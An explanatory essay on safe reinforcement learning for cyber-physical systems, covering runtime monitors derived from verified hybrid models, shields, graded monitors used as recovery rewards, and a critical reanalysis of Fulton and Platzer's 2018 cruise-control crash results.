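# Using runtime safety monitors as rewards for returning to safe states

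## Safety monitors, models and rewards

A runtime monitor is a program that checks whether a system's behaviour meets a stated condition while the system is running. In a car with automatic braking, the condition might be that the gap to the car in front exceeds the distance needed to stop. Engineers mostly use such monitors to trigger a backup controller when the condition fails. But a monitor can also return a number for how far the car meets or misses the condition, and that number can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions score well. A program that has strayed outside the situations its designers analysed may then learn to return to them. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer tried this on a simulated cruise control in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018).

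### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the learner observes a state, which describes the situation. For a car approaching a stop line, the state is its speed and its distance from the line. The learner picks an action, such as braking or coasting. The environment then moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, that chooses an action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

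A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

Fulton and Platzer used Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(x, a), for each state x and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Suppose the learner takes action a in state x, receives reward r and lands in state y. It then corrects the entry:

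$$Q_{\text{new}}(x,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(x,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q_{\text{old}}(y,b)\,\bigr]$$

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and the maximum is taken over all actions b available in y. Suppose the entry for braking is 4. The car brakes, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best entry is 10. With γ = 0.9, the estimate from this experience is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With α = 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way from 4 to 10, to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6.

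Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values if the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The last condition is dangerous for a car because it includes accelerating towards the line from two metres away. The theorem concerns the policy that learning eventually reaches and does not guarantee safety during learning. It also does not carry over directly to physical systems, because speeds and distances vary continuously. Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that even an endless series of experiments could not cover all of their combinations.

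### Proving a controller safe for a model

Formal verification starts from the opposite end. Before anything runs, engineers write down a mathematical model of the controller and of the physics, and prove that no behaviour of the model breaks a safety condition. Platzer and his colleagues write their models as hybrid programs, which combine discrete decisions (brake or accelerate) with differential equations for the motion in between. The theorem to prove has the form

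$$\varphi \rightarrow [\alpha^*]\,\psi$$

In this formula, α is one round of control and motion (not the learning rate), and the star means any number of rounds. If the starting state satisfies φ, then every state the model can reach satisfies ψ. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), on cyber-physical systems (physical machinery controlled by computers), works through the example of a car that must stay behind a fixed obstacle. The proof relies on the car always having room to stop. Without the disturbances that their version allows for, a car at speed v with braking B needs v²/(2B) metres to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s with braking of 5 m/s². Full braking preserves the condition because the stopping distance shrinks along with the gap. Acceleration preserves it only if the car would still have room to stop after accelerating for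 a full control interval. With acceleration of 2 m/s² and half a second between decisions, the car would cover 5.25 m, reach 11 m/s and then need 12.1 m to stop, so the controller may accelerate only if the gap exceeds 17.35 m. Engineers don't have to guess such conditions in advance, because they can't complete the proof without them.

A verified model usually permits several actions in a given state. The proof shows that these actions are safe, and the learner looks for the most efficient one.

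All of this is proved only for the model, which assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². Suppose rain cuts the real braking to 4 m/s². The car now needs 12.5 m to stop, so with a gap of 12 m it will cross the line, even though every step of the proof is still correct. Once the braking assumption is false, the proof guarantees nothing about the real car, not even a lower probability of safety. The same is true if an unusually grippy road lets the car stop early. Engineers simplify on purpose because a model with every physical detail would be too hard to analyse, so some mismatch is unavoidable.

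### From the proof to two monitors

The system therefore has to detect when the model stops being accurate, and *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also by Fulton and Platzer, makes this a precondition of any safe learning outside the model. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives the necessary checks from the verified model. Each check tests whether at least one run of the model leads from an earlier state to a later one. Testing this directly would mean solving differential equations while the car is moving, so ModelPlex uses the theorem prover in advance to reduce the test to arithmetic and comparisons. At runtime, a computer only has to insert the measured numbers. *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Qian and Mitsch, explains that this suffices because the safety proof covers every state the model can reach,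 and the check establishes that the observed state is one of them.

ModelPlex produces two monitors that are relevant here. The controller monitor checks a proposed action before the car carries it out, and returns true if the verified controller could have chosen that action in the current state. With a gap of 12 m at 10 m/s, it returns true for braking and false for acceleration. The model monitor checks the previous state, the action taken and the state that followed, and returns true if the model allows that change. Half a second of braking at 5 m/s² should slow the car from 10 to 7.5 m/s over 4.375 m. If the sensors show 8 m/s after 4.5 m, as they would on the wet road, the model monitor returns false.

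Behaviour that the verified model does not describe is off-model, but it is not necessarily dangerous. The monitor may also raise a false alarm, because some ways of deriving it produce a stricter check than the model requires. A model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, so any guarantee about the next moment also needs an assumption about how large deviations can get.

The two monitors also depend on each other. The controller monitor's list of permitted actions is reliable only if the physical model behind it is accurate, so the 2018 algorithm stops enforcing the list once the model monitor returns false.

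### From yes or no to a number

Both monitors, as ModelPlex delivers them, answer yes or no. For the car at the stop line, a graded monitor can instead report the margin:

$$m = \text{gap} - \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

At 10 m/s the car needs 10 m, so a gap of 12 m scores +2 and a gap of 7 m scores −3. These numbers have a physical meaning: if the model is right and the car brakes fully from now on, it stops 2 m before the line or 3 m past it. The sign carries the old verdict and the size adds the degree. Qian and Mitsch prove that their graded version of a ModelPlex monitor keeps the verdict in this way, except that a score of exactly 0 can be inconclusive. (They also give rules for conditions with several parts, where metres have to compete with metres per second.)

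The gain for learning shows up once the car is in trouble. Take the gap of 7 m at 10 m/s, and suppose the car also has an emergency brake of 8 m/s² that the verified model leaves out. After half a second the three available actions lead to these results:

| Action | Speed | Gap | Yes-or-no check | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 m/s | 2 m | no | −8 m |
| Ordinary brake | 7.5 m/s | 2.6 m | no | −3 m |
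| Emergency brake | 6 m/s | 3 m | no | −0.6 m |

A reward made from the yes-or-no check is the same in all three rows, so the learner can't tell from this step which action is better. Another half-second of emergency braking raises the margin to +0.6, and the check gives its first "yes". Q-learning could still learn this from the yes-or-no reward, but only after it happened to try both steps in a row and later updates carried the value back to the first. With the margin as reward, one trial of each action is enough to rank them. The difference becomes serious when returning to a safe state takes dozens of steps. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (2022) introduces intermediate rewards because infrequent rewards slow learning.

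A numerical score helps the learner only if it changes during the task. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) replaces yes-or-no conditions with graded ones, but the reward still stays at minus infinity until the learner completes the whole task. The paper's algorithm therefore adds partial credit for getting closer to the next stage.

Some conditions also depend on history, for example "slow down before entering the bend". Q-learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to future rewards, but speed and position are not enough here. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) therefore adds the monitor's memory to the state. The monitor stores the current degree of satisfaction in a register, and the learner receives its reward from that register. A policy can then pursue the goal using only the enlarged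 state.

Errors in the model also make the margin wrong. On the wet road, the car with a 12 m gap starts at +2. After half a second of braking, it is doing 8 m/s with 7.5 m left, so the formula gives a margin of 7.5 − 6.4 = +1.1. The car actually needs 8 m to stop, so it will cross the line. The margin should stay constant under full braking, so its fall suggests that something is wrong, but its positive sign still wrongly indicates that the car can stop in time.

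### Four properties of a state

The wet-road car is behind the line, has a positive margin and cannot stop in time. To describe it properly we have to keep four properties apart. A car is on-model if its motion matches the verified model. It is currently safe if it violates no safety condition at this moment. Its state is recoverable if some available sequence of actions still avoids failure. And it has already failed if a violation has occurred. For a car at 10 m/s with ordinary brakes only:

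| Situation | Motion fits the model | Currently safe | Recoverable | Already failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 12 m gap | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Grippy road (6 m/s²), 12 m gap | no | yes | yes | no |
| Wet road (4 m/s²), 12 m gap | no | yes | no | no |
| Dry road, 7 m gap | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dry road, 1 m past the line | yes | no | no | yes |

The safety theorem requires the car both to match the equations and to start with room to stop. The car in the 7 m case met only the first condition. Fulton and Platzer excluded starting positions of this type, from which even full braking would end in a collision, when they counted crashes in their cruise-control experiment. Whether a car can recover also depends on its available actions. With the emergency brake, the same car stops in 6.25 m.

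Whether a failure can be reversed depends on the task. A driver who exceeds a speed limit can slow down and comply again, but a collision is final. In these systems, recovery means returning from an off-model or unsafe state to the region where the safety argument applies. A recovery reward is the part of the reward that a learner receives for doing so.

Returning to behaviour that the model predicts accurately often also means returning to safety, but a designer has to check that it does. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes a graded model monitor that rewards a small error between the model's prediction and the sensors' observations, which is different from measuring the braking margin. On the wet road, the model predicts coasting perfectly and braking badly, so a reward based only on accurate prediction of the motion would rank coasting towards the line above braking.

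### Shields and rewards

A shield acts on the same information more forcefully. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a set of allowed actions for each state. If the policy chooses an action outside the set, the shield replaces it with an allowed one. In Q-learning, the natural replacement is the allowed action with the highest value in the Q-table. The learning rule can stay the same because the shield is outside it and only filters its output, as *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) notes. A controller monitor can serve directly as a shield.

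A reward changes how actions are scored but leaves forbidden actions available, so a learner can still choose one when something else outweighs the penalty. If crossing the line early earns 5 points and the violation loses 3, the learner will cross. Raising the penalty to 50 may not help. If hurrying ends in a violation only one time in twenty, the expected penalty is 2.5 points, which is still less than the 5 points gained. Qian and Mitsch found that some of their reward-trained vehicles broke speed limits, and they recommend adding a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared learners with and without a shield in a small grid world with lava. All of them received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. The unshielded learner reached a reasonable score but kept slipping in throughout training, while the shielded ones had few violations.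 Learners were penalized only once they slipped in, so the comparison doesn't show how well a graded warning would have worked.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) stresses that shields guarantee safety only within the assumed model. It also proves that no shield can be both safe and as permissive as possible when safety means keeping the probability of failure low. Qian and Mitsch warn that using a shield during training can make a system less safe in later operation unless the learner has also been trained to return to safe states. One compromise is to block the dangerous action and penalise the learner for proposing it, so that it gradually stops doing so. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this approach for human overseers.

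A shield can also reach states where it allows no action. At 10 m/s with a 7 m gap, the controller monitor from *Safe AI for CPS* rejects both acceleration and braking, because each of its two clauses requires room to stop. The margin still ranks emergency braking above coasting.

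## Adaptive cruise control, 2018: rewarding a return to the verified model

Fulton and Platzer's 2018 algorithm, Justified Speculative Control (JSC), restricts the learner to verified actions only while the model matches the sensor readings. When they don't match, the learner may try actions that nobody has proved safe, which they call speculating. They consider this justified because the model behind the safety proof has turned out to be wrong. A variant, JSCQ, also changes the learner's objective at that moment, from driving efficiently to getting back to situations that the model describes.

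### One step of the algorithm

JSC can wrap around almost any learning algorithm because it uses only two of the algorithm's functions, one that picks an action from a set and one that updates the learner after each transition.

1. The model monitor tests the last transition.
2. If the transition fits the model, the controller monitor removes every action that the verified controller would not allow, and the learner picks from the rest.
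3. If the transition does not fit, the learner picks from all actions, including unverified ones.
4. The car carries out the action, and the learner updates its Q-table (or whatever it uses instead) from the result.

Write CM for the controller monitor and MM for the model monitor. The learner may then take action u in state s_i if

$$CM(u, s_i) \;\lor\; \lnot MM(s_{i-1}, u_{i-1}, s_i)$$

In words, either the controller monitor accepts the action or the model monitor has rejected the last transition. At the very start there is no last transition, so JSC treats the test as passed. (The printed pseudocode never updates the variable that holds the last action, but the formal definition below it uses the previous action, which is clearly the intention.)

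JSC tests only the most recent transition and keeps no record of earlier failures. If a gust pushes the car, the learner can act without restrictions at its next decision. If the transition after that fits the model again, the restrictions return immediately.

Dropping the restrictions when the model is wrong can be safer than keeping them, because a list of safe actions derived from a false model may include one that causes a crash and omit the one that would prevent it. Fulton and Platzer's conference slides illustrate this with an obstacle, where the expected path is safe but the real one ends in a crash. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes the more usual arrangement, in which a monitor switches to a correct fallback controller. But if engineers verified the fallback with the same model, its proof no longer applies either.

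While the model holds, the restrictions also help the learner. Platzer explains that the monitors give immediate feedback on each action. Without them, the learner has to wait for a collision and then work out which of many earlier actions caused it. Later work has continued this half of JSC. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), for example, builds on the same idea of extracting controller monitors from verified controllers that leave several actions open.

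### The theorem and its assumption

The safety theorem assumes that engineers have proved the verified model never leaves its safe states, that the system starts in a state the proof covers, and that the model describes the environment accurately. If these assumptions hold, every state the learner reaches under JSC is safe, during and after training, whichever learning algorithm picks the actions.

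Fulton and Platzer define accuracy precisely. Let E(s, u) be the state in which the real system ends up after action u in state s. The environment is accurately modelled if, for every state s and every action u,

$$(s, u(s)) \in [\![ctrl]\!] \;\Rightarrow\; (u(s), E(s,u)) \in [\![plant]\!]$$

In this condition, ctrl is the decision part of the model and plant is the physical part. The double brackets stand for the set of all before-and-after pairs of states that each part allows. The condition requires that whenever the verified controller could have chosen an action, the model's equations permit the real outcome. It does not apply to forbidden actions, which JSC blocks anyway in an accurately modelled environment. But it covers every state, including states the car has never visited, so no amount of driving can confirm it.

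As in the stop-line example, the proof relies on the car always having room to stop. This condition is a loop invariant, meaning that it holds at the start, remains true after every round of control and motion, and implies safety.

A corollary replaces the assumption about the whole environment with a condition the car can check. If the model monitor has passed every transition so far, the current state is safe. After one failure, the invariant may no longer hold, and the corollary doesn't apply to later states even if the monitor passes every later transition.

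The theorem also makes no exception for rare events. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety analysis may not ignore a disturbance with a probability of 5%, because it could still occur during a long drive. They added an unmodelled disturbance with this probability to their cruise-control simulation, which made the assumption false. The theorem therefore did not apply, even though the model was right 95% of the time.

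Two smaller conditions apply. First, the pseudocode requires the verified controller to allow at least one action in every state. In the formal version, a learner with no permitted action stops, which a moving car can't do. Second, the guarantee extends to the policy engineers extract after training only if they also supply a fallback policy known to be safe.

### Two cars on a straight road

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed in response to the car ahead. Fulton and Platzer modelled a follower and a leader on a straight road, and reduced the two positions and two speeds to a gap g and a relative speed r. This reduction leaves the learner fewer states to explore. They say it also makes a return to a modelled state more likely after a disturbance.

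The relative speed is positive when the cars move apart, zero when the gap is constant, and negative when the follower is catching up. At r = −2 m/s the gap shrinks by two metres each second. The model is safe as long as g ≥ 0. (The paper defines the gap as an absolute value, which could never be negative; for the safety condition to mean anything, g has to be the leader's position minus the follower's.)

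The letters for the actions are easy to misread. The accompanying text describes A as the acceleration of the follower and B as its braking. In the formula, however, a relative acceleration of +A opens the gap, so physically the follower is slowing down, and −B closes it. The formula is the version that KeYmaera X would check, and its three choices are:

- open the gap with acceleration A, which is always allowed;
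- close the gap with acceleration −B, if enough room will remain at the end of the control interval T;
- keep the relative speed, but only if it is zero.

Whether there is enough room depends on the condition that the proof also requires at the start:

$$g \ge \frac{r^2}{2A}$$

This is the stopping distance from the earlier example, restated for two moving cars. With A = 1 m/s², a following car closing at 2 m/s needs a gap of at least 2 m.

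For the gap-closing action, the model applies the same condition to the state one interval later:

$$g + rT - \frac{BT^2}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{(r-BT)^2}{2A}$$

The left side is the gap after T seconds of closing, and the right side is the gap the follower will need by then. With a gap of 10 m, a closing speed of 2 m/s, B = 1 and T = 1, the gap after one second would be 7.5 m and the closing speed 3 m/s. The follower would then need 4.5 m, so the controller monitor allows the action. If the initial gap were 3.7 m instead, only 1.2 m would remain, and the monitor would reject the action.

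A controller that always increases its distance from the car ahead satisfies the proof, but it falls too far behind to follow that car. Fulton and Platzer therefore let Q-learning choose among the permitted actions.

The model is crude in two ways that matter for recovery. It squares the relative speed, so it requires the same gap whether the cars are separating or approaching. With a gap of 1 m and the cars moving apart at 2 m/s, the condition fails although the follower is in no danger. The model also assumes that the follower alone sets the relative acceleration. The most common way to leave the model in traffic would be for the leader to brake unexpectedly. The relative acceleration then differs from the one the follower chose, and the model monitor returns false.

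### JSCQ: a different objective off the model

When the model fails, plain JSC changes only the set of available actions, while JSCQ also changes the reward. Fulton and Platzer describe this second version in the abstract of their 2018 paper, where an agent that detects a violation "abandons efficiency" and tries to learn a way back to the modelled part of the state space. Their slides give the objective during a violation as "Don't hit the leader" for JSC and "Get back to modeled state space" for JSCQ.

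Schematically, the reward for a step is

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \text{ordinary driving reward} & \text{if the model monitor passes} \\ -d & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

where d is some measure of how far the car has departed from the model. The yes-or-no monitor decides which line applies, and a graded monitor supplies d. This second line is the recovery reward, and whether it leads the car to safety depends on d.

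The switch also makes the reward depend on history, since the follower can reach the same gap and speed by an ordinary transition or by a sudden disturbance. The Q-table would therefore need the result of the last test as part of the state. *Safe AI for CPS* says that the choice of action in the refined algorithm depends on this result, but not whether the table has separate entries for it.

### Three descriptions of the recovery reward

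Fulton and Platzer never state d as a formula in their papers or slides, and their verbal descriptions differ.

The 2018 conference paper defines the objective as the distance between the current state and the "modeled environment", and describes the learner as optimising for a return to the modelled portion of the state space. The equations of the two-car model hold for any gap and any relative speed, so they don't mark out a region to return to. The only region available is the one where the proof applies, g ≥ r²/(2A). If that is the region meant, d would be the number of metres by which the gap falls short of r²/(2A).

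*Safe AI for CPS*, from the same year, instead defines d as the prediction error mentioned earlier. This is the difference between the predicted and observed states at the same moment, regardless of whether either state is close to a collision.

Platzer reported in 2019 that a real-valued "degree of compliance" guided learners that had left the model to a "graceful recovery". This phrase fits the prediction error, but it could also mean a score for the whole monitor, including the safety tests that the verified controller performs before acting. Under the second reading, a learner that closes the gap without enough room would be penalized for that decision, even if the car moved exactly as predicted.

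The prediction error has the best support. Fulton and Platzer's slides for the International Test Conference show an example monitor under the label "Quantitative monitor as reward signal". The monitor consists of equations for the car's acceleration, speed and position after a given time, and doesn't include the safety test that the program performs before accelerating. The obvious way to turn an equation into a number is to measure the difference between its two sides. A small change in the reward's formal definition also suggests a prediction error. In the conference paper the reward depends on a state and an action, while in *Safe AI for CPS* it also depends on the resulting state, which a prediction error requires if disturbances are random.

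None of this establishes what the simulation computed. In their longer set of slides, Fulton and Platzer list converting monitors into reward signals as a problem to solve and name ModelPlex as the solution, again without a formula. The remaining places to look are technical report CMU-CS-17-127, which the conference paper cites for its proofs, and the published code of the cruise-control environment.

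The choice of reward would have mattered in the simulation, where a disturbance shortened the gap by a fixed amount at random, whatever the follower was doing. The prediction error would equal the size of the disturbance if one struck and zero otherwise, whether the follower was opening or closing the gap, so a reward based on that error alone couldn't teach the learner which action to prefer. Grading the whole monitor would at least discourage closing the gap without enough room. A reward based on the shortfall from the safe region would favour opening the gap whenever the cars were too close, but it would also penalise a follower that was pulling away quickly from a nearby leader, because the condition uses the squared speed.

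### The same error in three different situations

An example shows the difference between being close to the model and being safe. Let A be 1 m/s² and the control interval one second. The follower is closing at 2 m/s and takes the safest action in the model, which is acceleration A in the direction that opens the gap. During that second, a disturbance shortens the gap by 2 m, the same size as in Fulton and Platzer's first off-model test.

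Without the disturbance, the closing speed would fall to 1 m/s and the gap would shrink by 1.5 m instead of 3.5 m. At that closing speed, the follower needs a gap of 0.5 m to avoid a collision. The margin in the table is the actual gap minus the gap needed.

| Starting gap | Predicted gap | Observed gap | Prediction error | Margin before | Margin after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.5 m | 6.5 m | 2 m | +8 m | +6 m | off-model, safe |
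| 3.7 m | 2.2 m | 0.2 m | 2 m | +1.7 m | −0.3 m | no crash yet, unrecoverable |
| 3 m | 1.5 m | −0.5 m | 2 m | +1 m | −1 m | crash |

All three cars started with enough room according to the model, and all three took the best available action. For each car, the model monitor returns false and the prediction error is 2 m. A recovery reward based on that error would give all three the same score, although one has plenty of room, one is about to crash and one has already crashed.

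The shortfall from the safe region gives 0, 0.3 and 1 m, which is the right order. It has the opposite weakness, since it gives the first car no penalty. If the follower had lost 2 m because its sensors were failing, we would want to know, but the shortfall wouldn't show it.

The margin's level measures safety, and its change measures compliance with the model. The margin should stay constant here, as it should under full braking at the stop line, but in all three rows it falls by 2 m, which is the prediction error. Mitsch also proposes comparing safety margins in training with those in operation, because a difference may reveal conditions that the training environment lacked.

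Qian and Mitsch based their 2023 reward on a safety margin of this kind. The margin evaluates an action by its future consequences, whereas the prediction error measures how well the model explained the previous action.

The example also shows a weakness in dropping the restrictions after every failed test. If the follower starts at 5 m instead, the same disturbance leaves it 1.5 m behind the leader and closing at 1 m/s, with three times the room it needs. Opening the gap is still safe if no second disturbance follows, but JSC has made every action available. If the learner tries to close the gap with B = 1, the cars collide a second later at a relative speed of 2 m/s. The controller monitor would have been right to block this action, because the disturbance moved the car without changing how it responds to its brakes. The model monitor returns the same result here as it does on a wet road,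 where the brakes themselves no longer match the model and the old list of allowed actions is less reliable.

### When the check passes again

The car that started at 3.7 m is now 0.2 m behind the leader and closing at 1 m/s. Suppose the disturbance is over and the follower keeps applying acceleration A to open the gap. The model allows control intervals shorter than a second, so the monitor can test the motion again after a tenth of a second. By then the gap is 0.105 m and the closing speed is 0.9 m/s. The test passes because these values match what the equations predict from the new starting point.

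The car is still 0.3 m short of the room it needs, and it will hit the leader about an eighth of a second later. If the next test comes only after a full second, that test also passes because the model correctly predicted the crash, with both the predicted and observed gaps at −0.3 m.

This is possible because the monitor compares one state with the next and doesn't check whether the proof applies from the earlier state. The two-car model has no safety test for opening the gap, since that is always the best available choice. Any transition that follows the equations under this action therefore passes, even if it starts from a state where a collision is unavoidable.

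For JSCQ, passing the test also ends the recovery objective. The learner returns to its ordinary driving reward after a tenth of a second, and if d is the prediction error, it has fully recovered by that standard.

Restoring the restrictions can also do harm. Suppose the car has an emergency brake that opens the gap at 4 m/s² but isn't in the verified model. Right after the disturbance, the emergency brake needs only 0.125 m, so the car is recoverable, and JSC allows the learner to use it. If the learner spends the first tenth of a second on ordinary braking, the emergency brake would still be just enough, since it needs 0.101 m and the gap is 0.105 m. But by then the test has passed, so the controller monitor is in force again and rejects the emergency brake because it isn't in the model. A learner that uses the emergency brake immediately avoids this problem, because such strong braking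 doesn't fit the model and the test keeps failing. However, a reward for small prediction errors would penalise the learner for braking this way and give a higher reward to the ordinary braking that ends in the crash.

A sound test for recovery must therefore check that the latest transition fits the model and that the current state leaves enough room, which here means g ≥ r²/(2A). If both conditions hold and the model is accurate from then on, the safety theorem applies again with the current state as its starting point.

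Even the two-part test can't rule out another disturbance a second later. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer themselves class JSC among the methods that suggest what to do when the model fails but don't formally guarantee safety in that case. To get a guarantee, they turn to learning with several models at once. Platzer said of the recoveries in the simulation that the open question is what could prove safety in such cases, "not just observe recovery".

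## Adaptive cruise control, 2018: what the crash counts show

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC and JSCQ in simulation by counting crashes. They didn't record whether the follower recovered from a disturbance or how long it took, so the only evidence for the recovery reward is the crashes it seems to have prevented. The two algorithms differed most at the highest disturbance level, by 7 crashes across thousands of starting states.

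In all three experiments, Fulton and Platzer train a learner, stop the training and extract its policy. They then let the policy drive the follower from every possible starting state, meaning every combination of gap and relative speed. A start counts as a crash if the follower hits the leader, and as falling behind if the follower brakes so often that it loses track of the leader. Otherwise the drive is steady, which is the desired outcome. The learner uses plain Q-learning on a grid of rounded gaps and speeds, with the three actions of the two-car model.

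The three counts in every row of the first two results tables sum to 12,848 starts, but Fulton and Platzer mention 20,000 possible initial states in the text. They probably excluded starts from which even full braking would end in a crash. That would mean they excluded 7,152 starts, or 36% of the grid, but they don't give this number.

### An accurate model

In the first experiment, the simulated cars moved exactly as the verified model predicts. Fulton and Platzer compared JSC with ordinary Q-learning, which may choose any action at any time.

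| Training steps | Learner | Crash | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

JSC never crashed during or after training, as the safety theorem predicts. The ordinary learner crashed from more than 80% of the starting points, and a hundred times more training barely changed that rate.

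Zero crashes is easier to achieve than it looks, however, because Fulton and Platzer excluded the starts where a crash was unavoidable. A follower that always opened the gap would also have zero crashes, and the JSC policy came close to doing that. It fell behind from 97.8% of the starts after 1,000 steps and still from 96.3% after 100,000. Fulton and Platzer's table shows more than five times as many fall-behind states for JSC as for ordinary Q-learning, although they write that JSC encounters "significantly fewer fall-behind states".

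JSC produced between three and seven times as many steady drives as the ordinary learner, and the paper concludes that it learns more efficiently. Most of this advantage disappears among drives that didn't crash. JSC drove steadily in 2.2%, 2.4% and 3.7% of those as training increased, and the ordinary learner in 1.9%, 4.0% and 3.1%. This comparison isn't entirely fair to JSC, because the starts that the ordinary learner survived were probably easier. But it suggests that the restrictions mainly prevented crashes and did little to teach the follower to keep pace.

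The amount of training may explain why. With 12,848 starting states and three actions, the Q-table needs at least 38,544 entries. If a training step is a single decision, 1,000 steps can update at most 2.6% of them. A policy with so little experience can't have learned to avoid every crash, so the zero in the first row must come mostly from the controller monitor. (Fulton and Platzer elsewhere speak of training for a number of "simulations". If each step was a whole drive, the learner had much more practice, and its poor driving is harder to explain.)

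### A random shift towards the leader

For the second experiment, Fulton and Platzer made the model inaccurate. With a probability of 5%, the simulation changed the cars' relative position by −2 units, which moved the follower closer to the leader. They don't convert these units into metres. This experiment still used plain JSC, without a recovery reward.

| Training steps | Learner | Crash | Fell behind | Steady |
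|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | JSC | 3 | 12,539 | 306 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| 10,000 | JSC | 7 | 12,502 | 339 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 100,000 | JSC | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

Crashes fell from over 10,000 to fewer than 10, a drop too large to need a statistical test. This shows that the restrictions remained useful even without the safety theorem. But JSC again fell behind from more than 96% of the starts, and a follower that keeps opening the gap soon has so much room that a shift of 2 units can't cause a crash. The low crash count is therefore weak evidence about a car that stays close behind another, where the same shift would matter throughout the drive.

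In *A Short Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamilton points out that crashes appeared once the environment became uncertain, and argues that the method needs more development before anyone tests it in real safety-critical systems.

Fulton and Platzer attribute all the JSC crashes to "actuator faults", an odd name for a shift in position. Their later paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, instead describes the 2018 disturbance as a factor that multiplies the relative acceleration. Such a factor would make the prediction error depend on the chosen action, because multiplying the acceleration has no effect when the follower keeps its relative speed constant. A reward based on that error could then give the learner information about its actions, which it could not do with a fixed shift. The 2018 paper describes the shift explicitly, so it is the better account of what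 the simulation did.

### With and without the recovery reward

Only the third experiment tested JSCQ. Fulton and Platzer compared it with plain JSC at three levels of disturbance and counted the starts that ended in a crash. One number in their conference slides differs from the paper.

| Disturbance | JSC | JSCQ (paper) | JSCQ (slides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 | 16 |
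| 50% | 41 | 34 | 24 |

The two versions agree on the other five counts, so one of them probably contains a typo, but neither shows which. Hamilton reprints the first two results tables but not this one. The paper gives 34 and is the version published in the conference proceedings (Fulton and Platzer), so 34 is the number to use unless someone reruns the code.

The percentages are most likely probabilities, as in the second experiment. Fulton and Platzer describe a growing "positional perturbation", which could also mean a larger shift, but JSC's 3 crashes at 5% match the earlier result for the policy with 1,000 training steps. If every policy in this comparison was also trained for 1,000 steps, and a step is a single decision, then JSCQ received its recovery reward only about 50 times at 5% and about 500 times at 50%. That is very little experience for learning to recover when there are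 more than 38,000 entries to fill.

Fulton and Platzer conclude that the two algorithms perform equally well under small disturbances and that JSCQ begins to outperform JSC as the disturbance grows. The absolute difference is small. If the third experiment used the same 12,848 starts, JSC crashed from 0.32% of them at the highest disturbance level and JSCQ from 0.26%, a difference of 7 starts, or about 0.05 percentage points. This is a relative reduction of 17%, which would be useful if it were real.

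### Could the difference be chance?

The disturbances are random, and so is part of the training, so a second run of the same experiment would give different counts. Fulton and Platzer don't say how many times they trained each learner, and they give no error bars. We can still make a rough estimate of our own from the published counts. If crashes are rare and independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of n typically varies by about √n between repetitions. For the difference between two such counts, the standard error is the square root of their sum:

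$$\sqrt{41+34} \approx 8.7$$

The observed difference of 7 is smaller than one standard error. Even if the recovery reward had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about half of all repetitions, so the result looks like noise. If the disputed digit is as the slides give it, the difference is 17 and the standard error is 8.1. Chance would produce a difference of at least that size, about two standard errors, roughly one time in twenty, so the result would look like modest evidence of an effect.

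The other two rows add little evidence. The difference is 2 crashes at 25%, with a standard error of 5.8, and 1 crash at 5%, with a standard error of 2.2. JSCQ had fewer crashes in all three rows, which is mildly encouraging, but the difference in total crashes, 52 against 62, is still within one standard error.

Independence is a doubtful assumption here. All the starts in one cell of the table probably share a single trained policy, so one badly learned entry near the leader could cause several crashes at once, and the counts would then vary more than the estimate allows. They would vary less if the crashes came from a few starts that nearly always fail, or if Fulton and Platzer exposed both algorithms to the same sequence of disturbances. The second experiment gives some indication of the normal variation. With the disturbance held at 5%, JSC crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starts after different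 amounts of training, while JSC and JSCQ differ by only one crash at that level.

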